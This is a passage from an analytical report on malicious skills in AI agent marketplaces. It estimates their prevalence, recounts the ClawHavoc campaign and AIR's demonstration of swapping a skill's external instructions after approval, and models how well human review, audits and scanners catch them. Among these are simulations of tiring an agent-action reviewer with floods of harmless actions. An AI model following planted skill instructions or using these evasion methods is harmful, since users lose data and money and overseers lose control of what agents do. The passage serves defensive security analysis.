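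Errors by the software can't explain much of the gap. When the team compared the results with human labels, 86.7% of the software's flags were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 27% of skills were vulnerable in this broad sense.

The later study used stricter checks before counting a skill as malicious. Its researchers ran all 4,287 flagged skills on isolated test systems containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded what they did. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

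Liu and colleagues also report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". That wording seems too strong, because the later study's software flagged a similar share of skills as suspicious and only 3.7% of those turned out to be malicious. If the same proportion of the high-severity skills were malicious, they would make up about 0.2% of the December collection, which is close to the later result. This is only a rough check, because the two sets of patterns were not identical.

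### What the two counts leave out

Both studies probably missed some malicious skills. Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills, 17% of those they first collected, because the developers' repositories no longer existed. They point out that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among these, since marketplaces and users try to remove them.

In the later study, 94,093 skills matched none of the suspicious patterns, so nobody ran them. If one in 1,000 of these was malicious, the total would be about 251 instead of 157. The tests also had a 60-second time limit, and a skill might have behaved differently with more time or a real account. Neither study could detect harmful changes a developer made after the researchers had taken their copy.

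The count of 157 may also be too high, because Yang's team rechecked those skills and judged only 95 malicious, which would lower the share from 0.16% to 0.10%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* presents the marketplaces' removal of all 157 as independent confirmation, but a marketplace has little reason to keep a free skill that security researchers have reported, even if the evidence is doubtful. The experts in Etteib's study confirmed 131 malicious skills among about 135,000, also 0.10%, though they read only the skills a detector had flagged.

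### ClawHavoc

ClawHub had a far higher share of malicious skills in early 2026. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. The first known malicious skill appeared on 27 January, and three more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

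The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi says that a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

Attackers disguised the skills as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and connections to Google Workspace. The instructions began with installing another program, which stole passwords, files and cryptocurrency. Antiy CERT describes supporting documents of 500 to 700 lines, probably written with AI, in which the harmful step looked like routine setup. People with technical training could also fall for this because they were used to AI tools that need extra software.

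By 5 February, Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts.

| Account | Malicious packages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 677 | 57% |
| Second largest | 390 | 33% |
| Third largest | 60 | 5% |
| The other nine together | 57 | 5% |
| **Total** | **1,184** | **100%** |

This total is much higher than Koi's because it counts every malicious package that ever appeared on ClawHub, including those already removed. Dividing it by the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up wouldn't give a valid percentage, because most of the malicious packages were no longer among them.

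ClawHub's operators removed skills by hand and added a report button. ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three users had reported. This could limit the damage from an obvious attack, but it relies on people noticing the harm, and three hostile users could presumably get an honest competitor's skill hidden. Antiy CERT found that all 60 packages from the third-largest account were still available, with 14,285 downloads between them, though nobody knows how many of those downloads led to a theft.

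### How common malicious skills are

Other audits of ClawHub from the same period gave very different results. Snyk, which sells software security tools, combined automatic scanning with human checks, and *ClawdPwned* assessed skills against a standard list of security risks for language models.

| Audit | Skills examined | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
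| Koi, update of 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 (under 8%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 (1.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any security issue | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |

Snyk's 36.8% is a count of risks, much like the 26.1% from Liu and colleagues. The technical report on the scan, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), classes direct access to a bank account as a medium risk but notes that such skills are "not inherently malicious". A legitimate budgeting skill could therefore be among the 1,467.

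The share of skills that Koi found malicious was six times Snyk's, which is harder to explain. Attackers were adding hundreds of skills in a day and ClawHub was deleting them, so when each auditor copied the marketplace may have made a large difference. The auditors may also have defined "malicious" differently.

The results look more consistent without ClawHavoc. Of the other 2,522 skills in Koi's first audit, only 6 (0.24%) were malicious. In the January study, one actor accounted for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills, and excluding that actor's skills lowers the malicious share from 0.16% to 0.07%. A few people who upload near-copies in bulk can evidently account for most of the base rate.

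A reasonable estimate is that between one in 1,000 and one in 300 published skills is malicious in an ordinary month. ClawHub's automatic verdicts from the end of May fit this range, with 206 of 67,453 skills classified as malicious. When attackers flood a marketplace that anyone can publish to, the share can rise to 2% to 12% or higher. Bitdefender estimated about 17% for ClawHub's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

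All these figures cover only published skills. The share of malicious skills could be higher among submissions where a marketplace rejects some, and marketplaces rarely publish what they reject. The figures also exclude MCP servers, which may attract different attackers.

The bulk uploads make part of a reviewer's job easier. A reviewer who identifies one skill from a campaign can search for others with the same text, and a marketplace could block an account that publishes 354 skills in a day without waiting for anyone to read them. The six skills that Koi found outside the main campaign would be much harder to find. Two of them were working market search tools with a backdoor in the middle of otherwise ordinary code.

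### What got past ClawHub's new screening

After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and ClawScan. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that people could still download:

- Two supposed assistants for financial traders led to a program that stole data from Mac computers. They used nearly the same approach as ClawHavoc, but ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one of them and had no verdict on the other.
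- A skill for connecting online services also installed a data-stealing program. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly reported it in March, and it was still available in mid-May.
- A financial adviser steered people towards products that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without changing the skill.
- A cryptocurrency skill made agents pool their users' money in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token cheaply before anyone else.

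ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. The findings show that the screening had gaps, but not how large they were, because there is no total to compare the five with. Unit 42 also had a commercial reason to look for failures, since its parent company sells protection against them.

The last two skills are borderline cases of "malicious". Many honest websites earn commissions, so a reviewer would have to decide whether users knew about the arrangement and whether it distorted the advice. Unit 42's evidence includes an explicit instruction to always use the commission links, and the data came from a web address that researchers had already connected with other attacks. A reviewer who didn't know about the address's history might reasonably have called the skill suspicious rather than malicious.

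### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026, the security company AIR reported that it had put a fake skill through the whole approval process. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill offered to design web pages using Google's Stitch and was aimed at people without technical training. AIR submitted it to a popular marketplace repository on GitHub with about 36,000 stars, and the project accepted it a few days later. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram.

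The skill's instructions sent the agent to an outside set-up page that AIR controlled, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. The scanners that AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, passed the skill. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page's content with its own instructions. In this demonstration, the new instructions only made agents send AIR their users' email addresses, but an attacker could have used the same method to steal files.

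AIR reported reaching roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR is the only source for those figures and for its claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the 26,000 figure to AIR. The company had a commercial interest, since it was preparing its own managed marketplace at the time. It formally launched in September with a product that screens what agents receive from outside tools (SiliconANGLE, *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents*, 2026).

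There is some outside support for the scale. The skills.sh page *brand-landingpage* (2026) lists a skill with the same name as AIR's, in a repository with 37,600 stars, and records 27,500 installs. A copy of that repository's introduction, GitHub's *Agentic Plugin Marketplace*, gives the same total of 156 skills as the news report, so the listed skill is almost certainly AIR's. But an install doesn't show that an agent later opened the altered page, and some installs may have come from researchers or automated systems.

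The weakness is better established than the number of agents. The Hacker News notes that the scanners check only the submitted package. Three weeks before AIR's report, another security company, Trail of Bits, got harmful skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners that skills.sh uses.

### What a person could have seen before accepting AIR's skill

The project accepted the skill after a few days, but The Hacker News doesn't report what the maintainer checked. Someone may have studied the skill during that time, or the request may only have waited in a queue.

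Automatic audits from the time better show what was visible. On 23 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) rated a skill of the same name safe. The audit noted that the skill sent the agent to an outside page to install software and called this "a standard setup procedure". It also described the address as the vendor's, although AIR, not Google, owned it. On 2 May, Gen Agent Trust Hub also passed the copy in the popular repository, again noting the outside downloads.

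The link was therefore probably visible to anyone who read the instruction file. A careful reader could have checked the address, found that it wasn't Google's, and refused the skill until the publisher explained. But the link led to genuine documentation, so even a fairly diligent reader who only opened it could have been reassured.

A person choosing the skill by its description would have had no such clue. According to its description on awesomeskills.dev, *wshobson/brand-landingpage* asks about a brand's colours and typography and then builds a page. The description doesn't mention installing software.

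ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* audit covers another page-design skill that uses Stitch, published from a different account with no known connection to AIR. All 64 antivirus services found the skill clean, but the audit warned that it gave the agent too much freedom to install software before the user had clearly agreed. That warning would also have been useful for AIR's skill. However, NVIDIA's scanner listed seven concerns about Brand Frontend, including that it created a zip file without telling the user. A busy reviewer could easily have dismissed the serious concern along with the rest.

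### Whether a careful reader could have caught them

A reviewer can fail to stop a harmful tool because they misread it, because nobody asked them to read it, or because it wasn't harmful yet when they reviewed it.

| Case | What a reader could have found at approval | Whether a person read it first |
|---|---|---|
| Most ClawHavoc skills | The harmful step was in the instructions | Apparently not, since publishing was open |
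| Two market search tools with hidden access | The harm was visible only in the code | Apparently not |
| The 157 skills from the January study | Suspicious text or code was in the package | No, because the marketplaces listed public repositories without vetting |
| Two later copies of the ClawHavoc approach | The harmful step was in the instructions | Known checks were automatic |
| The financial adviser skill | The commission rule was visible, but not later changes to the products | Known checks were automatic |
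| AIR's skill | An address that was not Google's, with nothing harmful behind it yet | A project accepted it, but how closely anyone read it is unknown |

Nearly all the known malicious skills contained something a reader could have found, but the marketplaces that carried them didn't require anyone to read a skill before it was published. These cases are therefore evidence of missing review and give almost no information about how often reviewers fail. A fairly modest human check could have stopped much of ClawHavoc, provided the marketplace had enough people to do it.

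Audits probably undercount skills that turn harmful later, because most examine a single copy of each package. A scan in April would have found nothing harmful behind AIR's link. Only repeated checks, or a report from someone who saw the agent misbehave, would have revealed the change.

### Which predictions the cases support

The best-supported idea from code review is that attackers go where review is weak. ClawHavoc's publishers did not need a reviewer's approval, and the xz Utils attacker had avoided needing it by becoming a maintainer. AIR demonstrated that a harmful change can avoid review even when a project has to accept the original skill.

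AIR's result also fits the prediction that reviewers will neglect material outside the main file, but doesn't confirm it, since nobody recorded what the maintainer opened. It fits the prediction about trust in a publisher's reputation too, but doesn't confirm that either. Song's participants said ratings made them less vigilant, and AIR's skill benefited from stars earned by other people's work. But the Instagram advertisement may have brought in most of the users, who might never have looked at the stars.

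The code review experiments predict that reviewers will recognise a familiar attack more easily than one they have to work out. A reviewer who had read Koi's account of ClawHavoc should therefore have recognised the two copies in May. The commission and token skills are more like the negative-days flaw in the holiday experiment, because a reviewer has to trace where the money goes to see who benefits. These cases suggest where to test the prediction, but they don't include detection rates for either kind of attack.

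These cases can't be used to test the prediction about length either. ClawHavoc's longest documents were longer than the largest change in Baum's experiment, but ClawHub had no reviewers whose performance anyone could compare.

The timing of the campaign makes the prevalence effect more worrying. A reviewer at ClawHub would have encountered four known malicious skills between 27 and 29 January, then 386 on 31 January. If the effect applies to skills, the reviewer would have been worst at spotting the first four, when a warning would have been most useful.

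## Calculating what human review can catch across a marketplace

The known malicious skills can't show how many a team of reviewers would have stopped, but five inputs are enough for a rough estimate.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Skills in the marketplace | 67,453 | ClawHub at the end of May 2026 |
| Malicious skills | 206 | ClawHub's automatic verdicts, assumed correct |
| Detection rate | 29% | 23 of 80 correct identifications in Song's study, assumed to apply to skills |
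| False alarm rate | 5% | Assumption |
| Time per review | 15 minutes | Assumption |

The 206 may include skills that don't attack the person who installs them. Koc and colleagues describe one such skill, which ClawHub judged malicious because it promoted ways to evade websites' bot detection. The detection rate comes from only 20 people, who judged MCP servers. If they were a random sample of reviewers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 43%.

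A false alarm rate of 5% probably overstates how well marketplace reviewers recognise harmless tools. Song and colleagues did not report false alarms, but if every participant had named four of the 13 servers as malicious, 57 of the 180 judgements of harmless servers would have been wrong, a false alarm rate of 32%.

### Reviewing every skill once

The basic formulas are:

- Hours = skills × minutes per review ÷ 60
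- True flags = malicious skills × detection rate
- False flags = harmless skills × false alarm rate

Reviewing all 67,453 skills would take about 16,900 hours, or 11 people for a year if each spends 1,500 hours reviewing. They would catch about 59 malicious skills, miss 147 and flag about 3,360 harmless ones, so one flag in 58 would be correct. Spending an hour checking each flag would add about 3,400 hours.

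The next table changes one input at a time. The 54% is the rate for people with a security role in Song's study, and Koi found the 12% base rate on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

| Change | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | False flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 147 | 3,362 | 1 in 58 |
| Detection rate of 54% | 112 | 94 | 3,362 | 1 in 31 |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 59 | 147 | 672 | 1 in 12 |
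| False alarm rate of 32% | 59 | 147 | 21,295 | 1 in 361 |
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 19 | 48 | 3,369 | 1 in 175 |
| Base rate of 12% | 2,327 | 5,767 | 2,968 | 1 in 2.3 |

When malicious skills are rare, as they ordinarily are, the number of flags depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. A marketplace could therefore save a lot of work by helping reviewers recognise harmless skills, but this alone would not stop additional malicious ones.

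Five-minute reviews would take only 5,600 hours, but the 29% detection rate may not hold for them, because Baum's experiment suggested that faster reviewers may miss more.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two people review every skill and the marketplace acts if either flags it. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a malicious skill is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 51%. The detection rate rises from 29% to 49%, which means catching 101 malicious skills instead of 59. The review hours double, and the false flags nearly double to about 6,560 if they are also independent. The first reviewer catches one malicious skill for every 285 hours of work, and the second catches one that the first missed for every 400 hours.

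Assuming that reviewers' misses are independent is usually too optimistic, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proved this for repeated use of the same method on software faults. The chance that both attempts miss a fault equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in the miss rate across faults. A skill that the first reviewer misses is more likely to be a difficult one, so the second reviewer is more likely to miss it too.

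The table compares three invented marketplaces in which one reviewer catches, on average, 29% of malicious skills. In the second, 18% of malicious skills are as easy to catch as the SQL injection in the holiday experiment (65%), and the rest are as hard to catch as the negative-days flaw (21%). In the third, a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of 36% of the malicious skills and no chance of catching the rest.

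| How difficulty varies | One reviewer | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious skills equally hard | 29% | 49% | 64% | 82% |
| Some easier than others | 29% | 46% | 59% | 75% |
| Most invisible to every reviewer | 29% | 35% | 36% | 36% |

In the third marketplace, a second reviewer would catch only 12 more harmful skills, and each would take about 1,400 hours of review to find. Such shared blind spots are plausible because everyone who reads the manifest will miss harmful code on a remote server.

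Littlewood and colleagues also showed that two different methods can catch more together than they would if their misses were independent, provided each is good at finding what the other misses. For example, one person could read a skill's instructions while another runs the skill and watches what it does. If two methods each caught 29% of malicious skills and never caught the same one, together they would catch nearly 58%. Choosing a better reviewer might also work. One person who matched the 54% detection rate of Song's security specialists would catch more than two average reviewers together, in half the hours, though that rate comes from only six people.

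People may also work less carefully when they know someone else is checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports experiments in which participants watched an automated system for failures, alone or with a partner. Those who shared the task found 25% fewer failures, and pairs did no better than one person unless they expected individual feedback. If sharing the work lowered each marketplace reviewer's detection rate by a quarter, two reviewers whose misses were independent would catch 38% instead of 49%.

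Human Reliability (2024) cites a systematic review by Koyama and others that found insufficient evidence that double-checking medication reduces errors compared with a single check. It also distinguishes independent checks from checks where the second person already knows the first person's answer. A marketplace that pays for a second review should hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, who may otherwise mostly agree with it.

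### Random audits

A marketplace that can't review every skill could check a random sample. A 1% audit would cover about 675 skills and take 169 hours. It would include about two of the 206 malicious skills, and reviewers would catch 0.6 of them on average.

For any particular malicious skill, the chance of being both sampled and caught is 1% × 29%, or about 0.3%. An attacker who uploads many skills runs a much larger risk. The chance of catching at least one is:

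1 − (1 − share audited × detection rate)ⁿ, where n is the number of malicious skills

The largest ClawHavoc account uploaded 677 malicious packages, according to Antiy CERT. If all had been available at once, a 1% audit would have had an 86% chance of catching at least one.

| Malicious skills from one account | 1% audit (169 hours) | 5% audit (843 hours) | 10% audit (1,686 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
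| 1 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 13% | 25% |
| 60 | 16% | 58% | 83% |
| 677 | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that reviewers judge each skill independently, which is unlikely for near-copies. Koi reported that the 335 ClawHavoc skills in its first audit all used nearly identical tactics. A reviewer who doesn't recognise the trick in one may not recognise it in any of them. In the extreme case where one reviewer sees the whole sample and recognises either every copy or none, the 86% falls to 29%. Dividing the same sample among three reviewers whose chances of recognising the trick are independent would raise it to 59% without adding any reviews.

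Random audits therefore work best against bulk uploaders, whom a marketplace can often identify anyway by counting uploads. These audits provide almost no protection against an attacker who publishes one carefully made skill.

### Choosing which skills to check

Scanner results can help a reviewer catch many more malicious skills in the same hours. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. The table shows what one reviewer would catch in each group, assuming the same 29% detection rate.

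| Skills reviewed | Number | Hours | Malicious skills caught | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by VirusTotal | 5,225 | 1,306 | 43 | 30 |
| Flagged by exactly one scanner | 29,153 | 7,288 | 35–39 | 186–208 |
| Whole marketplace | 67,453 | 16,863 | 59 | 285 |
| Flagged by SkillSpector | 32,856 | 8,214 | 4 | 2,041 |

The comparison favors VirusTotal because ClawHub used its results to decide which skills were malicious. Even so, the choice of scanner evidently matters a lot. Reviewing the skills that SkillSpector flagged would be a much worse way to find these 206 skills than picking at random, although it might be a good way to find legitimate skills with excessive permissions.

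Koc and colleagues propose that people label a set of skills that includes extra cases where scanners disagree. This would help a marketplace learn which scanner to trust, but the second row of the table suggests only a modest advantage for catching malicious skills, since most flags raised by only one scanner come from SkillSpector.

A reviewer can also mistakenly clear malicious skills that a scanner has flagged. If the marketplace releases any VirusTotal-flagged skill that its reviewer considers harmless, a reviewer with a 29% detection rate will clear 107 of the 150 malicious ones.

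Weighting by permissions may not narrow the review much, because risky permissions can be common. In a keyword search by Koc and colleagues, 79.8% of skills mentioned operations involving sensitive data or ways of sending it out. Reviewing only those skills would still take about 13,500 hours. Because the search matched words rather than actual permissions, a marketplace would need a more precise measure that publishers can't avoid by rewording their instructions.

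Weighting by installs aims to protect more users, not to catch more malicious skills. Suppose the most popular 1% of skills account for half of all installs. Reviewing them takes the same 169 hours as a 1% random audit but covers half the installs instead of about 1%. If malicious skills are as common there as elsewhere, reviewers will catch the same number, but each catch will protect about 50 times as many users on average. However, a new skill has no installs, so it won't be reviewed this way until many people have installed it.

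A marketplace still has to review some skills at random because no scanner flagged 50 of the 206 malicious skills. Suppose it has 1,500 hours, enough for 6,000 reviews. If it reviews all 5,225 VirusTotal-flagged skills and 775 chosen at random from the rest, it will catch about 43 malicious skills, compared with 5 if it chooses all 6,000 at random. The 775 random reviews account for only 0.2 of those catches. They are useful mainly because they can reveal a kind of attack the scanner misses, and they also let the marketplace estimate how common such attacks are.

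### Measuring reviewers with seeded test items

The 29% comes from other people doing a somewhat different task. A marketplace can measure its own reviewers by adding seeded test items to their queue. If a reviewer catches a share p of n items, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 50 items and a true detection rate of 29%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. If the measured rate is 29%, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 16% to 42%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 316 items.

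Fifty items are enough to identify a reviewer who catches far fewer than most, but not to reliably rank reviewers with similar scores. If one reviewer catches 20 of 50 and another catches 14, the difference is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of 18 points. A marketplace should hesitate to reward or dismiss anyone over a difference like that.

A reviewer who spends 1,500 hours a year on 15-minute reviews completes 6,000. If 1 in 100 is a test item, meaning a malicious skill planted to test the reviewer, they see 60 test items a year and need ten months to reach 50. They would also see about 18 real malicious skills at ClawHub's base rate, so the test items would make bad skills roughly four times as common among the skills they review. If the prevalence effect applies to skills, this would probably raise the detection rate a little, but removing the tests later could undo the improvement.

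The result applies only to attacks like those in the test. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 obvious instructions to steal passwords may still miss a skill that steers users towards bad investments. Giving the same 50 items to every reviewer would measure the team's performance on those items more precisely, but wouldn't make the items more representative.

The marketplace also needs harmless test items, or it will reward reviewers for flagging everything. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of harmless items, testing them on 200 such items gives an estimate of that rate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

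### When a sample contains nothing bad

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen skills and find nothing malicious. If they never miss a malicious skill, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the marketplace's skills are malicious. The usual shortcut for calculating this limit is to divide 3 by the sample size. A rate of 1% would still mean about 670 malicious skills in a marketplace of this size.

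With a 29% detection rate, the upper limit rises to about 3.5%, or 2,300 malicious skills. ClawHub's base rate was 0.3%, or 206 malicious skills. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no malicious skills 40% of the time, and reviewers with a 29% detection rate would find none 77% of the time.

To show that the base rate is below 0.3%, perfect reviewers would need to check nearly 1,000 skills and find no problems. Reviewers with a 29% detection rate would need to check about 3,400, which would take 850 hours. This is another reason to measure the detection rate, which is needed to judge how reassuring a clean audit should be.

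### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

The calculation so far uses the same detection rate however many skills a person reviews. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets worse with each additional item and found that sending this reviewer more items could make the system less safe.

The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents. Turan chose them to include many difficult cases and labelled them by hand. Of these actions, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automatic guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allowed those below a threshold and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer.

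The reviewer stopped every dangerous action up to a fixed number of items, its capacity. Beyond that, its chance of stopping one fell by 2 percentage points with each further item until it reached 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the chance was 50% at item 50 and 20% from item 65 onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
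|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest guard sends the reviewer an intermediate number of actions. Sending too few means the guard allows dangerous actions without review, while sending too many means the reviewer is already tired when many of the dangerous actions arrive.

Turan says clearly that this follows from assumptions about people, not measurements of them. The assumed reviewer starts out perfect, gets worse at a constant rate and never recovers during the queue. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which instead assumed that people warm up before they decline. That study also simulated its reviewers and left out short-term recovery, so it doesn't provide independent evidence about real people.

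Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which is some evidence that reviewers' performance declines when they answer quick prompts. The evidence from the longer reviews in Baum's experiment was mixed. A person who spends 15 minutes on each skill can review at most 32 in an eight-hour day, so the numbers in Turan's model may not apply to skill review.

The order of the queue matters more than the headline result suggests. Consider a reviewer with a capacity of 25 and two groups of skills. A scanner rates 20 as risky, of which 10 are malicious, and it rates 80 as low-risk, of which one is malicious. Turan's formula gives these results:

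| What the reviewer sees | Malicious skills missed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Only the 20 risky skills | 1.0 |
| All 100 in random order | 4.9 |
| All 100, with the risky ones first | 0.6 |

Sending low-risk skills to human review does harm only if the reviewer sees them before the risky ones. If they come last, they can't make earlier reviews worse, and even a very tired reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a problem that would otherwise get through unreviewed. A marketplace can sort its queue this way, whereas people approving an agent's actions usually have to review them in the order they arrive.

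An attacker could also tire the reviewer by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer capacity of 25. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy. A flood of harmless skills might tire a marketplace's reviewers in the same way, so limiting how many skills one account can submit for review could protect their attention.

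### How publishers respond to the chance of being caught

Every calculation so far has treated the number of malicious skills as fixed, but some attackers will stay away if they expect to be caught, and others will change their methods. Researchers study these responses with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket if the chance of a check multiplied by the fine exceeds the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, checking more than 5% of passengers makes dodging unprofitable. Avenhaus says Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule, yet the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One explanation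 is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A publisher who can recognise a reviewer's test account has a similar advantage.

Avenhaus shows that when an inspector may miss violations, breaking the rules stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. The penalty therefore has to exceed the gain multiplied by the ratio of the chance of escaping detection to the chance of being detected.

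| Review plan | Chance of catching a given malicious skill | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% random audit | 0.3% | 347 |
| 10% random audit | 2.9% | 34 |
| Full review by one person | 29% | 2.5 |
| Full review by two people with independent misses | 49% | 1.0 |

In early 2026, attackers on ClawHub faced almost no penalty for being caught, because one who lost a week-old GitHub account could soon use another. Even full review by two people would therefore not deter someone who hoped to steal cryptocurrency. Review before publication could still block individual skills, but if the reviews were independent, an attacker who submitted three times from different accounts would have a 98% chance of getting at least one skill through.

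*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves that raising penalties or making audits cheaper can only help the auditor in its model. But in that model, an audit always exposes a lie and never accuses an honest person. In the marketplace example, 57 of every 58 flags are wrong, so automatic bans would fall mostly on honest publishers. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) includes a cost of punishment for a related reason, since harsh fines can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. A marketplace could impose severe penalties more safely if it first confirmed each flag by a more reliable method.

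False alarms also weaken deterrence directly by making honesty less rewarding, since an honest publisher may have a skill delayed or rejected anyway. In Avenhaus's model, if the test is good enough, the inspector can still make honesty the best choice by announcing a suitable false alarm rate in advance and keeping to it.

Blocki and colleagues assume in their model that attackers will eventually learn the audit plan. The auditor commits to a probability of checking each target, and the attacker then chooses the most profitable one. A good plan still works if the auditor announces these probabilities, as long as nobody can predict which items the auditor will pick. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to auditors who can each check only some targets. This would suit a marketplace where some reviewers can't read code, because a reviewer who can't understand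 the harmful part of a tool does little to deter its publisher.

Publishers can also respond to weighted sampling by changing the features that determine the weights. If attackers can test their skills with VirusTotal before submitting them, the earlier plan of 5,225 flagged and 775 random reviews becomes much less effective. If all 206 malicious skills passed the scanner, that plan would catch fewer than one, while 6,000 random reviews would still catch about five. The weighted plan remains better until nearly nine in ten of the malicious skills that VirusTotal now flags can evade it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies how to divide audits among several features that people can manipulate, and finds that computing the best division becomes hard when the ways of cheating overlap. A marketplace may have to settle for a reasonable mix of reviews and revise it as attackers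 adapt.

Publishers can change a skill after it is approved, so the timing of re-checks matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. Suppose a marketplace can re-check a skill once in 12 months, the check always works, and the penalty equals the publisher's gain. The paper's formula gives a 1 in 13 chance of checking in the first month, 1 in 12 in the second if no check has happened yet, and so on. A publisher who knows the marketplace has committed to this schedule will avoid harmful changes while the check is still to come. After the check, nothing in the model deters a harmful change for the rest of the year, so a marketplace should avoid letting publishers know that it has used its last check.

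## Review designs that could work for a whole marketplace

Browser extension and phone app stores have dealt with hostile publishers for much longer than agent marketplaces, and the largest receive millions of submissions a year. Developers who depend on other people's code have also found ways to divide the work of checking it. The experience of both groups helps predict how much each review design would help a skill marketplace, what resources it would require and which harmful tools it would miss.

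### Stores that review before listing

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google used automatic analysis and human experts to screen Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to its browser. Over three years, Google found 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all those submitted, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. The team put its detection rate at 96.5%.

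That is far above the 29% in Song's study, but Google could count only the malicious extensions that someone eventually found, so the true rate was probably lower. The fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection, about 1% of the malicious ones, still infected more than 50 million users. A marketplace should therefore record both how many tools it missed and how many people each one reached.

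The 10% base rate is much higher than the estimate of one in 1,000 to one in 300 for published skills. This is some evidence that a store receives far more malicious submissions than anyone later finds in its listings. A higher base rate would also make a reviewer's flags more useful. If a reviewer catches 29% of malicious items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, about two flags in five would be correct at a 10% base rate, compared with one in 58 at ClawHub's.

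Google still vets every new extension before users can install it, according to *It's not Easy* (2025). Yet *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that extensions with security problems stayed in the store for years and affected almost 350 million users. That figure includes users of vulnerable extensions as well as malicious ones, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 50 million. The paper also found that roughly 60% of extensions stay in the store for only a year, which means much of the reviewing goes into extensions that soon disappear.

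Apple publishes more detailed numbers about its App Store. The table combines Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* with its press release *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

| App Store in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 (23%) |
| Submissions approved after an earlier rejection | 387,087 |
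| Submissions rejected for hidden or undocumented features | Over 22,000 |
| Apps removed for changing after review to commit fraud | Nearly 59,000 |

Most of the rejected submissions weren't attacks, so the 23% doesn't show how well review detects attacks. Apple cited its performance rules in 1.35 million rejections and its safety rules in only 151,000. The 22,000 submissions with hidden features are better evidence that review can stop disguised behaviour, though nobody knows how many more Apple missed.

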